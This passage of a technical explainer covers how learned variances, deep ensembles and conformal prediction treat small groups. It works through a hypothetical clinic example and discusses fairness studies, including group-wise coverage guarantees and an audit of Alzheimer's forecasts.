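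Learning a variance still reduced accuracy somewhat. Training with squared error was statistically tied for the lowest error on all 12 standard regression datasets tested. The β-weighted loss was tied on 9 with β at 1 and on 7 with β at 0.5, and the plain likelihood loss was tied on 5. Seitzer and colleagues suspect that this problem is the main reason practitioners often use one constant variance for everybody. A constant variance avoids the problem, but it assigns the same uncertainty to new and long-registered patients.

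Another remedy, the "faithful" loss, trains the mean on squared error and fits the variance without letting it affect the mean. *CAAL* (2026), a study of atmospheric data, uses both the β-weighted and the faithful loss as standard baselines.

### When low weight is the right weight

One reply is that noisy cases should count for less. Suppose two groups share the same true mean, and a clinic has 100 patients from each, with noise variances of 1 and 4. Weighting all patients equally estimates the mean with an expected squared error of 0.0125. Weighting each patient by one over their group's noise variance reduces this to 0.008, the lowest error any weighting can achieve. With equal weights, the clinic would need over 50% more patients from each group to reach the same error.

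Seitzer and colleagues accept this argument where the predicted variance reflects real noise. They note that some people see the weighting as an advantage because it lets a network ignore outliers. They object to it for cases that are hard to fit but contain little noise. Which kind of case a dataset contains depends on the task, so they let the modeller choose β. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, all of these losses have the same best mean. They differ in how a limited model uses its capacity.

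When applied to groups, the reply also assumes that they share the quantity the model is estimating. If their true means differ and the model has to give them one prediction, correct weights move that prediction towards the less noisy group's mean. With two groups of equal size and noise variances of 1 and 4, the prediction would be a fifth of the way from the less noisy group's mean to the noisier group's, instead of halfway. Thin records add noise, so a group with thin records can lose influence over a shared model even when the model estimates that group's variance perfectly.

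### Evidence on social groups

Few studies have tested whether the trap makes predictions less accurate for social groups. In *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that it gives rare cases too little influence on training. They estimated people's ages from photographs, among other tasks, and counted an age as rare if the training data had fewer than 20 images of it. Their method trains the mean on squared error and gives more weight to cases with rare ages and large predicted uncertainty, whereas the likelihood loss gives less weight to cases with large predicted uncertainty. On one face dataset, the average error at rare ages fell from 13.4 to 9.9 years, while the error at common ages rose from 6.7 to 7.0.

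However, the main comparison is with squared error, which doesn't have the trap, so the gain is better evidence for giving rare cases extra weight than for the harm the likelihood loss does. Part of the gain also came from a separate term that reshapes the network's internal representation; without it, the error at rare ages was 10.8. Zhou and colleagues also define rarity by the outcome, whereas social groups usually differ in a feature such as ethnicity, and their members can have any outcome. *LiLAW* (2025) is more relevant to social groups. It also gives harder cases more weight, and on census income data this narrowed most of the measured gaps by sex, race and age. But it deals with classification, so it doesn't test the Gaussian likelihood loss either.

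Rosenblatt and Witter ran the closest test, comparing the plain likelihood, β-weighted and faithful losses on five regression datasets common in fairness research. The three were almost equally well calibrated, scoring 0.35, 0.34 and 0.34 on the communities data, for example, where lower is better. This is weak evidence against the trap, because the benchmark used boosted decision trees, while Seitzer and colleagues' explanation depends on how a neural network forms its features. The main results also don't report the error of the predicted mean for each group, which is where the trap would appear.

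Rosenblatt and Witter report that models that predict a variance were fairer, without any step designed to make them fairer. They measured the distance between the two groups' distributions of predictions, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely separate. For models that predict a variance, they drew simulated outcomes from each person's predicted distribution and compared those. On the law school data, the distance was 0.965 for an ordinary model and 0.196 for the likelihood model.

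Much of that difference could come from the measure. Suppose a model predicts 4 visits for everyone in one group and 6 for everyone in the other, so the distance between the groups is 1. If the model keeps the same predictions and adds a standard deviation of 4, the distance between the simulated outcomes falls to 0.2, but anyone who acts on the predicted means would still treat the groups just as differently. In the law school data, the distance between the groups' actual outcomes was 0.484, so the gap in the likelihood model's simulated outcomes was smaller than the real one. If a variance is too large because of a poor fit, it will hide differences between groups in the same way.

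### Learning a variance from a few cases

Even without the trap, a small group's variance is hard to learn. With n observations from a normal distribution, the relative standard error of the estimated variance is √(2/(n − 1)), which is 32% for 20 observations and 3% for 2,000. If the true variance is 9, then 95% of estimates from 20 patients will fall between 4.2 and 15.6, and 95% of estimates from 2,000 patients will fall between about 8.5 and 9.6. The likelihood loss uses the estimated variance to weight each patient, so a patient with an estimated variance of 4.2 instead of 9 counts for about twice as much as she should.

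Noise estimates for real outcomes are often less accurate than this formula suggests. Clinic visits per patient have a long upper tail because a few patients come very often, and those patients dominate the estimate. If visits followed an exponential distribution, a standard example of a long tail, the relative standard error of the noise estimate would be about 64% with 20 patients and 6% with 2,000.

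Noise estimates from few cases also tend to be too low. The model fits its mean to the same patients used to measure its errors, so the errors look smaller than they will be for new patients. In a linear model that fits 5 parameters to 20 patients, the squared error on those patients averages 25% less than the true noise variance. A flexible network can come close to memorising all 20. Seitzer and colleagues note that overconfident variances are a known weakness of this kind of training. A group with few examples can therefore get a variance that is too large because the model fitted it badly, or too small because the model memorised it.

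Some methods account for uncertainty in the variance estimate itself. One replaces the normal distribution with a Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails and so assigns more probability to large errors. In Seitzer and colleagues' tests on 12 datasets, this method tied for the best likelihood on 10, while the plain Gaussian loss did so on 3. Methods that also start from a prior assumption about the variance matched or beat the β-weighted loss on accuracy in some of the smallest datasets. They take more computation, and one of them roughly doubles the training time.

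### Who gains from an ensemble

Averaging several models should help most where the models disagree. For squared error, the error of the average prediction exactly equals the average error of the models minus the variance between their predictions. In the first section, five models predicted 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7 visits for one patient, and 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10 for another. If both patients make 8 visits, the average prediction of 6 has a squared error of 4 in each case. The individual models have an average squared error of 4.4 for the first patient and 14.8 for the second. Averaging therefore reduces the error by 0.4 and 10.8, which are the variances between the predictions.

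This seems likely to help groups with few examples, since variance should be the largest part of their error. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) tested which groups gain in practice. A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting settings. They trained 1,000 networks, some to predict age, gender or race from images of faces and the others to recognise chest X-rays without abnormal findings. They then compared ensembles of ten networks with their individual members on 15 combinations of prediction task and group.

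The ensembles were more accurate than their members every time, but the groups did not always gain equally.

| Change from ensembling, in percentage points | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in true positives found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces: predicting age, gap by gender | +2.2 | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| Faces: predicting age, gap by race | +2.2 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| Faces: predicting gender, gap by age | +1.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
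| Faces: predicting race, gap by gender | +1.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The models predicted whether a person was aged 40 or over. The gap in positive predictions is the difference between men and women in how often the model gave the positive label. The same pattern for age and gender appeared when Schweighofer and colleagues tested the models on faces from another source. On X-rays, the gap in positive predictions moved by at most 0.2 points for any group, and the largest change in any fairness measure was 0.8 points. The ensembles also gained little in performance on X-rays.

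The ensemble was more accurate for both women and men, but the benefit was unequal and the gap in positive predictions widened. For women, it made fewer false positives while the true positive rate stayed the same, so they got the positive label less often. For men, it made fewer false positives and also found more true positives, so their rate of positive labels did not change. Schweighofer and colleagues mention earlier work by Ko and colleagues, which looked at accuracy within groups and found ensembles purely beneficial.

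Schweighofer and colleagues explain the pattern by how much the ensemble's members disagree about each group. They measure disagreement as the logarithm of the average probability that the members give to the right answer, minus the average of the logarithms of those probabilities. This is the counterpart of variance for squared error. In the example tasks they compare, disagreement differed clearly between groups where ensembling widened or narrowed gaps, and hardly at all where it didn't.

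Two controlled experiments support this. In both, networks had to tell T-shirts from shirts in small pictures. In the first, each input for one group contained the same picture twice, while each input for the other contained two different pictures of the same kind of garment. Networks could rely on either picture for the second group, so they disagreed more there, and only that group gained from ensembling. In the second experiment, Schweighofer and colleagues replaced the extra picture with random noise, then gradually blended a real picture back in for one group. As that group got more real information, the networks disagreed more about it and the gaps widened.

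These experiments varied the content of the inputs, and their explanation doesn't involve sample size. The group with richer information was the one that gained. If the same holds for the clinic, an ensemble might help patients with thin records less, because their records give the models fewer different features to rely on. Having few examples could have another effect. Members of a deep ensemble all learn from the same patients, so their disagreement reflects random starting settings and only partly reflects which patients the clinic happened to see.

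Schweighofer and colleagues tried weighting the ensemble's members unequally, which gave results between those of the ensemble and a single model. Setting a separate decision threshold for each group after training, known as Hardt post-processing, worked better. A threshold is the predicted probability above which the model gives the positive label. For single networks, any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gave similar accuracy. The ensembles had better calibrated probabilities and a clear best threshold for each group. On age prediction, group thresholds brought the ensemble's gender gap back to the level of a single network and slightly raised its accuracy. When the target was a gap of 5 points, the ensemble kept its accuracy while the single networks lost some.

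The method needs to know each person's group when the model makes its decision, which not every setting allows. It also needs enough people from each group to set the thresholds, so it is least reliable for groups with few examples. With 50 actual positives from a group, the standard error of its true positive rate can be as large as 7 points, compared with the 1.7-point gap that ensembling added on age prediction.

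### Whether model uncertainty is higher for small groups

The clinic could use model uncertainty to find the groups that need more examples if that uncertainty measured how little data each group had. It does for a simple average, where the variance of the estimate is 1/n. It may not when groups share a model, because an ensemble's models can all learn mostly from the majority and agree on the same wrong prediction for the minority. Evidence from real data is also mixed.

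Kuzucu and colleagues applied their measure, the variance between draws of a network's weights, to COMPAS. Researchers use this dataset of offenders' records to predict who will reoffend.

| Group | People | Model uncertainty | Estimated noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,175 | 0.0006 | 0.230 | 70% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.0004 | 0.158 | 68% |
| Women | 1,175 | 0.0003 | 0.160 | 77% |
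| Men | 4,997 | 0.0006 | 0.205 | 68% |
| Under 25 | 1,347 | 0.0010 | 0.346 | 64% |
| 25 to 45 | 3,532 | 0.0005 | 0.171 | 71% |
| Over 45 | 1,293 | 0.0002 | 0.103 | 75% |

Model uncertainty was higher for men and for Black people, who were the larger groups. The youngest and oldest groups had almost the same number of people, but model uncertainty was more than four times as high for the youngest. Kuzucu and colleagues conclude that the number of examples can be misleading, and suggest that the data on some groups may be biased or unbalanced.

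The arithmetic of probabilities may also explain part of the pattern. Changing a network's weights shifts a prediction near 50% much more than one near 0% or 100%. The same small shift in the log-odds moves a probability of 50% about 2.8 times as much as a probability of 10%, which makes the variance nearly 8 times as large. Estimated noise is also highest near 50%, and the two columns in the table rise and fall almost together. So this measure of model uncertainty may partly reflect which groups have predictions near 50%. In this dataset, 48% of the men and 35% of the women reoffended.

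On census data about income, model uncertainty was higher for Black people (2,817 examples) than for white people (25,933), and higher for women (9,872) than for men (20,380), although the paper's text describes the gender gap as unfavorable to men. Model uncertainty was 151 times as high for Black people and 521 times as high for women. Differences this large are hard to believe, because if model uncertainty fell in proportion to the number of examples, the ratios would be about 9 and 2. The groups with higher model uncertainty also got more accurate predictions, at 86% against 77% for race and 87% against 73% for gender. Kuzucu and colleagues acknowledge difficulties with the ranges of their uncertainty estimates.

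Their third dataset shows how incomplete records can raise both model uncertainty and estimated noise, even for the larger group. It contains video diaries from 639 women and 322 men, used to detect depression. When the model used only the sound, model uncertainty was 0.022 for women and 0.016 for men, estimated noise was 0.28 for women and 0.22 for men, and accuracy was 63% for women and 75% for men. The dataset's creators had cut every recording off at about ten minutes, and women lost more because their recordings tended to be longer. Kuzucu and colleagues attribute the difference to this cut. Adding more recordings of women, shortened in the same way, would not restore the lost material.

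Rosenblatt and Witter criticise two measures of uncertainty that count the votes of an ensemble, because votes discard how close each model's decision was. One measure is based on how often two randomly chosen models disagree, and the other on how likely the split of votes would be if each model had tossed a coin. If a hundred models all give a patient a 51% chance of coming back, the vote is unanimous and both measures indicate near certainty, although her outcome is almost a coin toss.

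In Rosenblatt and Witter's tests, both vote measures changed a lot with the maximum depth of the decision trees, a setting for which several values work equally well. For the person most affected, the standard deviation of the estimate across depths was 0.40 to 0.45 for the coin-toss measure and 0.21 to 0.26 for the disagreement measure, compared with 0.07 to 0.13 when they computed uncertainty directly from the predicted probability. A group's estimated uncertainty could therefore depend on a technical setting unrelated to the group. People with higher vote-based uncertainty also didn't have more widely spread errors.

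The plain spread between an ensemble's predictions was the most stable measure, but it was badly calibrated for regression. Its penalty for improbable outcomes ranged from 3.9 to 200 across the five datasets, while the three likelihood losses stayed below 0.5. The spread covers only model uncertainty. A hundred models can give nearly the same expected number of visits for a patient whose actual number varies widely. If the stated variance is 0.0025 and the prediction misses by 1, the penalty is nearly 200. These results are evidence against using the spread as a prediction's total uncertainty, but they don't show that it is a bad measure of model uncertainty alone.

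Medical images allow a more practical test of whether the uncertainty estimates flag the model's mistakes equally well in each group. Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023, *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*) removed the most uncertain predictions step by step and measured the accuracy gap between groups among the rest. If the estimates work for both groups, the gap should shrink. In an ordinary model of skin lesions, the gap between patients aged 60 or over and younger patients did shrink. The older patients had fewer training images, but their predictions were slightly more accurate before any were removed (78.7% against 76.8%).

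Mehta and colleagues then discarded images until both age groups had equal numbers for each type of lesion. The initial gap fell from 1.9 to 0.6 points, although accuracy fell a little for both groups. But the gap now widened as they removed uncertain predictions, so the model made confident mistakes more often in one group than in the other. The same thing happened with a model that estimated cognitive test scores from brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. Balancing the numbers of patients under and over 70 narrowed the gap slightly but increased the errors for both groups.

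Part of the harm probably came from the smaller training sets. For the brain scans, balancing meant keeping only 163 of the 440 older patients, which cut the training set from 603 patients to 326. Another method kept all the data and gave more weight to whichever group had the larger loss. It produced the lowest errors on the brain scans, and the gap narrowed as uncertain predictions were removed. On skin lesions, the same method improved accuracy only marginally and left a gap in some types of lesion. For the rarest type, which had only 24 test images in each age group, the gap grew slightly, but a handful of cases could account for the change.

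## Coverage on average and coverage for each group

The variances and ensembles described so far can overstate or understate a group's uncertainty. Conformal prediction instead uses a trained model's errors on people outside its training data to guarantee coverage, however poor the model is. But the basic guarantee holds only on average over everyone, and extending it to each group is hardest for groups with few cases.

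### Split conformal prediction

In the usual version, split conformal prediction, a clinic that wants 90% intervals would:

1. divide its past patients at random into a training set and a calibration set;
2. fit the model on the training set alone;
3. give each calibration patient a score for how badly the model missed, such as the distance between predicted and actual visits;
4. sort the n scores and take the one in position k as the threshold, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1) rounded up;
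5. give each new patient an interval with every number of visits whose score would not exceed the threshold.

With 99 calibration patients, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 4 visits, a prediction of 6 becomes an interval from 2 to 10. When the outcome is a label, the score can be one minus the probability the model assigned to the true label, and the prediction set includes every label whose score is no higher than the kth smallest calibration score.

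The guarantee assumes that the calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Random draws from one population are exchangeable, and *FedCF* (Srinivasan, Vadlamani and colleagues, 2025) points out that some kinds of dependent data are too. The new patient's error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the sorted list of everyone's errors. Her interval contains the true value exactly when her error is among the k smallest, which has probability k/(n + 1). That probability is at least 90%, and if no two errors tie, it is less than 1/(n + 1) above 90%.

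This argument holds even for a bad model, which makes large errors on the calibration set and so gets a large threshold and wide intervals. The argument fails if the clinic opens a branch in a retirement town and uses thresholds from its existing patients. It also fails if the clinic calibrates on patients from the training set, because the model's errors on them will be smaller than its errors on new patients.

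### How an average hides a failure

The 90% coverage applies to a patient drawn at random from all patients. If 95% of patients have 92% coverage and the other 5% have 52%, the average is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%. The clinic's overall check would find the correct 90% coverage, even though the intervals for the smaller group miss about half the time.

When average coverage is 90%, a group's share of patients limits how low its own coverage can be. Coverage for everyone else can't exceed 100%, so a group that makes up a share p of patients must have coverage of at least 1 − 0.1/p. That is 80% for a group with half the patients and 50% for a group with a fifth of them. For a group with a tenth or less, the minimum is zero. Even if the intervals for the 5% group never contained the true value, 94.7% coverage for everyone else would bring the average to 90%.

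### Calibrating each group separately

In *With Malice Towards None*, Romano and colleagues propose equalized coverage, which requires intervals to reach the chosen coverage within every group. Their method starts with intervals from quantile regression. Each calibration patient's score is the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval, with a negative sign if the outcome is inside. If the interval runs from 2 to 9 visits, a patient who made 12 visits scores 3 and one who made 8 scores −1.

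To build an interval for a new patient, the method uses only the calibration scores from her own group. It takes the score in position k as the threshold, as before, and moves both edges outwards by that amount. A threshold of 1.5 turns an interval of 2 to 9 into one of 0.5 to 10.5. If the original intervals were too wide for the group, the threshold is negative and the edges move inwards.

Scores within a group are exchangeable too, so the ranking argument works inside each group. By Theorem 1 in the paper, each group's coverage is at least 1 − α, where α is the permitted share of misses. If no scores tie, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n_a + 1), where n_a is the number of calibration cases from the group. With a 90% target, these bounds put coverage between 90% and 92% for a group with 50 cases, and between 90% and 90.02% for a group with 5,000. Lemma 1 in the preprint, which the theorem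 relies on, misprints 1 − α as α in both bounds, but the theorem and its proof use the right expression.

The guarantee is the same whether the underlying model is trained on everyone or only on the patient's own group. On the medical survey data, training on everyone gave slightly narrower intervals for both groups. Romano and colleagues also offer a version that calibrates the interval's two edges separately, so that at most 5% of outcomes fall below the interval and at most 5% above it. Each edge then needs its own 95% threshold, which requires more cases.

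### What a small group pays

With 8 calibration cases and a 90% target, k is 9, but there are only 8 scores. The standard rule then sets an infinite threshold, so the interval includes every possible number of visits. A finite interval requires at least 9 cases at 90%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. The same rule applies when the groups are outcome classes, and *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) gives any class with too few cases an infinite threshold.

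Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, prove that this limit applies to any fixed rule that uses only the group's own cases and has to work for any distribution. Suppose such a rule returned a finite interval after 8 calibration cases with tiny errors. If nine people arrive in random order, eight with tiny errors and one with an error too large for that interval, then one time in nine the person with the large error is the new patient, and the interval misses the true value. That makes the miss rate 11.1%, above the permitted 10%. A method that also uses data from other groups can avoid the limit.

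Above the minimum, the excess margin shrinks quickly. The last column of this table compares the average margin with the margin that would give exactly 90% coverage when errors follow an exponential distribution.

| Calibration cases in the group | Position of the threshold | Average coverage | Standard deviation of coverage, in points | Excess margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th | 90.0% | 9.0 | 23% |
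| 18 | 18th | 94.7% | 5.0 | 52% |
| 19 | 18th | 90.0% | 6.5 | 11% |
| 50 | 46th | 90.2% | 4.1 | 5% |
| 500 | 451st | 90.0% | 1.3 | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 4,501st | 90.0% | 0.4 | under 0.1% |

Coverage comes in steps of 1/(n + 1), which is why going from 18 patients to 19 makes such a difference. With 18, the threshold has to be the largest error, and the margin is 50% larger than it should be. Aldirawi and Guo show that, when each outcome is either covered or missed, no fixed rule that ignores the order of the cases can avoid these steps.

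The standard deviation matters because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn, and the clinic has only one. The actual coverage with that set is a draw from a beta distribution. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) plots this distribution for several sizes and warns that, with few cases, coverage often ends up well below the guaranteed level. With 50 cases, about one calibration set in nine gives a group less than 85% coverage, while with 5,000 almost none do. So two groups can have the same guarantee, but the smaller one is much more likely to get coverage far from it.

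### Measuring a gap between groups

The clinic could check each group's coverage on a fresh set of patients, but this is also hard when the group is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a group's coverage is 85% instead of 90%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, the clinic needs about 250 test patients from that group. With 40 patients, the standard error of the coverage estimate is 4.7 points.

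Comparing measured coverage across several groups tends to overstate how much they differ. Suppose the clinic tests 12 groups with 40 patients each, and every group truly has 90% coverage. The highest and lowest measured coverage will still differ by about 15 points on average, by chance alone. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that all the common summaries of such gaps are too high on average. For the variance between groups, the excess equals the average sampling variance of the groups' measurements, so they subtract it.

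Resampling the data to estimate a range for the gap adds more noise, which Lum and colleagues also subtract. After the correction, gaps in the census income data that had looked statistically significant no longer did. Some combinations of race and gender in those data contain fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one. Analysts often leave such groups out, so nobody checks how the model performs for them.

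This bias affects how to interpret the most direct test of group-wise calibration on small groups. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, predicted how 4,591 US adults answered a five-point survey question about the expected impact of AI. They divided people into 12 groups by race and education, with between 32 and 355 calibration cases each, and repeated the experiment on 100 random data splits. With their best model and one threshold for everyone, coverage differed by an average of 13.5 percentage points between the best- and worst-covered groups. With a separate threshold for each group, the gap rose to 14.7 points, and the average prediction set grew from 3.24 to 3.28 labels. They conclude that group-wise calibration is not a dependable remedy.

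Most of that 13.5-point gap is probably noise. Twelve test groups of these sizes would show a gap of roughly 12 points even if each had exactly 90% coverage, and the measured gap without survey weights was 11.5 points. Rafe and Das averaged each group's coverage over the 100 splits before comparing groups. These averages ranged from 86.7% to 92.3% with one threshold, and the range narrowed to 89.7% to 93.5% with group-wise calibration. Coverage for Black college graduates, the worst-covered group with one threshold, rose from 86.7% to 92.5%.

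Some of the wider gap still affects anyone who uses the method once, because thresholds from 32 or 45 cases vary a lot between calibration sets. Rafe and Das also tried a compromise that averages the group's threshold with the overall one, giving the group's own threshold a weight of n/(n + 50). The weight was 0.39 for the smallest group and 0.88 for the largest. With this compromise, the measured gap was 13.3 points and the sets averaged 3.25 labels. The compromise has no proven coverage, because an averaged threshold no longer has a known position in the sorted list of scores.

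### Why no method can cover every individual equally

The strictest aim would be 90% coverage for each patient given everything in her record, so that no subgroup falls short. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) cites proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that, when the features vary continuously, any method guaranteeing this without assumptions about the data would produce intervals of infinite average length. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar results for estimates of a person's expected outcome.

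The reason is close to Aldirawi and Guo's argument about 8 cases. If any feature is continuous, no calibration patient has exactly the same record as a new patient, so the new patient is a group with no calibration cases. If we assume that patients with similar records have similar outcomes, coverage for each individual approaches the target as the data grow, but that is little help to a group with few cases now. Most practical methods guarantee coverage only for a limited collection of groups, and they differ in how they choose those groups.

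### Overlapping groups

A patient can be new to the clinic, over 65 and a woman. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, so there is soon too little data to calibrate each combination separately. Aldirawi and Guo calibrate each original group instead, and give a patient who belongs to several groups the union of their intervals. Every group keeps its coverage guarantee, because the union contains the true value whenever any one of the intervals does. However, people in several groups get wider intervals than they need.

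Aldirawi and Guo also test a single shared threshold, set to the largest that any group requires. This threshold gave smaller prediction sets in some experiments and larger ones in others. But if any group has fewer cases than the minimum, everybody gets the largest possible set.

Another approach is to predict the threshold. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes *batch multivalid conformal prediction*, which fits one quantile regression with a base threshold and an adjustment for each group. The clinic's base margin might be 4 visits, with 2 more for new patients and 1 more for people over 65, so a new patient of 70 gets a margin of 7. With ten attributes, this method needs 11 numbers instead of 1,024 thresholds.

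Estimating more adjustable terms weakens the guarantee for small groups. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) quotes a bound of Kd/(n + 1) on the coverage error of such methods, where d is the number of adjustable terms, n is the number of calibration cases and K rises as the groups get smaller. For a group with a share p of the patients, K is 1/p. With 2,000 calibration cases and 10 terms, the bound for a 5% group is 10 points, so its coverage could in principle be 80% when the target is 90%. With one term, the bound is 1 point, about the same as the upper bound in Romano and colleagues' theorem.

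### Merged groups and learned groups

A group that is too small to calibrate alone can share a threshold with groups whose errors look similar. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) does this for classes of outcome by sorting them into clusters and calibrating each cluster. This guarantees coverage for each cluster, but for each class only if the classes in a cluster have the same distribution of scores, and there may be too little data to check that. Classes too small even for clustering get a threshold calibrated on all cases together, as *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* describes, so they have only the average guarantee.

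Srinivasan and colleagues relax the goal instead. The user chooses the largest acceptable gap in coverage between groups, and their method searches for the smallest thresholds that keep an upper bound on the gap below it. The method is designed for institutions that can't pool their records, and it needs at least 2K/c cases for every combination of a group and a favourable label, where K here is the number of institutions and c is the accepted gap. For example, five hospitals that accept a gap of 10 points need 100 cases of each combination between them.

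All these methods need someone to name the groups in advance. A method by Zhou and Sesia searches for the groups by checking coverage one feature at a time and recalibrating for the features with the worst results. In *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that this method can't find a group such as "white women or Black men", because checking race or gender alone reveals no problem. They train a neural network to compress each person's features and find the group with the lowest coverage, subject to a minimum size. Each person's prediction set is the union of the ordinary set and sets calibrated on samples of the learned group.

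Xu and colleagues tested this on artificial psychiatric diagnoses that were harder to predict for people with one of two combinations of colour and gender. Their method reached 90% coverage for that group at every sample size. A version of the earlier method that searches for two features also reached 90% with 500 cases, but its prediction sets were considerably larger. Searching for two features gives that version an unrealistic advantage here. The new method also did best on 12,960 nursery school applications.

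In both tests, Xu and colleagues made one sizeable group harder to predict and then used their method to search for it. Their error bound grows as the learned group shrinks, so the method is weakest for groups with few cases. A search for the worst-covered group will also find some groups that look badly covered only by chance, and Lum and colleagues make a similar argument about gaps.

### An audit of Alzheimer's forecasts

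*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines group coverage in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. The models use data from a single visit to predict a patient's brain scans, other disease markers and cognitive scores 12, 24 and 48 months later. A forecast counts as covered only if every measurement at the later visit falls inside its predicted range.

They used two cohorts, ADNI (400 people, 26 measurements) and OASIS-3 (658 people, 7 measurements). They chose a high-risk group in advance for each of nine attributes, except for sex, where they used men by convention. One attribute was available only in ADNI, which leaves 17 pairs of cohort and attribute. Two forecasting models and two coverage targets bring the total to 68 combinations.

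The abstract reports that a single threshold for the whole population gave these groups too little coverage in 57 of the 68 combinations (84%). That is hard to reconcile with the results Zhong and colleagues report later in the paper, where the single threshold fell short for 44% of the high-risk groups and separate thresholds fell short for 71%. The 57 therefore seem to be the combinations in which at least one of the two standard methods failed.

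Groups defined by medical risk (genetic risk, diagnosis or severity) had coverage 6.1 points below target on average, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 8.9. Groups defined by sex, age, education or race were on target on average, but coverage was about 5 points short for people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points short for people with little education.

The table gives the coverage for five groups in ADNI with one of the two models. APOE4 is a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's.

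| High-risk group (test visits) | 90% target: one threshold | 90%: own threshold | 90%: repaired | 95% target: one threshold | 95%: own threshold | 95%: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of APOE4 (45) | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
| Aged 80 or over (103) | 85.4% | 89.3% | 93.2% | 97.1% | 92.2% | 96.1% |
| Non-White (81) | 95.1% | 81.5% | 95.1% | 100% | 82.7% | 97.5% |
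| Alzheimer's diagnosis (55) | 89.1% | 70.9% | 90.9% | 94.5% | 76.4% | 94.5% |
| Dementia rating above 4 (40) | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |

Separate thresholds did so badly because a typical group had only about 17 calibration visits at each time horizon. An infinite interval is useless to a doctor, so Zhong and colleagues used the largest calibration error when a group had too few cases for position k to exist. Expected coverage is then n/(n + 1), or 83% for a group with 5 cases. Across 1,346 small groups, real coverage differed from this formula by an average of 0.2 percentage points. This failure, which the researchers call rarity, disappears when groups have more cases.

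The single threshold also fails for groups that have more very large errors than the population does, because a threshold that suits the population is too low for them. More calibration data doesn't help, because the single threshold would still be too low. Across 90 larger groups, coverage fell as the group's own threshold rose relative to the population's (correlation −0.83). Rarity does more damage at a 95% coverage target, where the minimum number of cases is higher, and large errors do more damage at 90%.

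The repair has three steps. First, each group gets its own threshold, which deals with the large errors. Second, to get more cases per group, Zhong and colleagues divide the people into ten parts and score each part with a model trained on other people. They then calibrate each part on the scores from the other nine, which raises the number of visits in the typical group from about 17 to 78. Third, no group's threshold may fall below the population's.

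The repair raised coverage over the single threshold by 4.3 points on average across the 17 pairs, and by 6.7 points for the groups defined by medical risk. It brought 91% of the high-risk groups up to target. Its ranges were typically 1.2 times as wide as those from a single threshold calibrated on the same pooled cases, and 2.1 times as wide for people with a dementia rating above 4 at the 90% target. A leading method that fits the thresholds by regression reached about the same coverage, but its ranges for the medical-risk groups were wider.

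The averages are better evidence than the individual rows, since the rise from 82.5% to 90% in the last row is a change from 33 visits to 36 out of 40. The proven guarantee is weaker than the results. Reusing data across the ten parts lowers the guaranteed average coverage to slightly under 80% for a 90% target, and there is no guarantee for individual groups.

Coverage was lowest for people in two high-risk groups at once. Among APOE4 carriers with a dementia rating above 4, the single threshold gave 64% coverage against a 90% target. A separate threshold for APOE4 carriers raised this to only 73%, because carriers with severe dementia still had larger errors than other carriers. The full repair raised it to 86% but made the ranges more than twice as wide. The typical calibration group had only 12 visits, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that no adjustment made after training can guarantee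 coverage from so few.

### Objections about labels and width

Group-wise calibration requires knowing each person's group, but a lender may not be allowed to use race, and a clinic may never have recorded it. Romano and colleagues argue that ignoring a protected attribute doesn't prevent discrimination, and that nobody can check a model's coverage for a group without knowing who belongs to it. They note that gender-neutral scores for the risk of reoffending can overstate the risk for women, so some places, including Wisconsin, use gender-specific scores. They concede that their method works only where somebody has recorded each person's group.

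A newer method needs group labels only during calibration, because the rule that produces its intervals uses only the other features. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization*, adjust this rule to minimize the worst pattern of coverage errors across groups. They tested it on US communities, predicting violent crime rates without using racial composition as a feature. The existing methods failed to keep the target coverage across racial groups, and the new one came closer.

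This works to the extent that the other features reveal the group. In Bao and colleagues' simulations, coverage became less equal as the link between the features and the group weakened. Two people from different groups with identical features must get the same interval, even if one is much harder to predict. When the features do reveal the group, the intervals depend on it indirectly, which may not satisfy a law that forbids using it. The theory bounds the average squared coverage error, so it doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for each group as Romano and colleagues' theorem does.

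The other objection is that equal coverage can leave a small group with wider intervals, which some would call unfair in itself. Romano and colleagues reply that the difference should be visible. A wide interval shows a decision maker that the prediction for this person is uncertain, and may prompt someone to collect more data, record better features or look for bias in how the model was built. A narrow interval with 80% coverage would hide that uncertainty. They describe intervals with both equal coverage and equal length as the mark of fair treatment, but they don't want to force the lengths to match.

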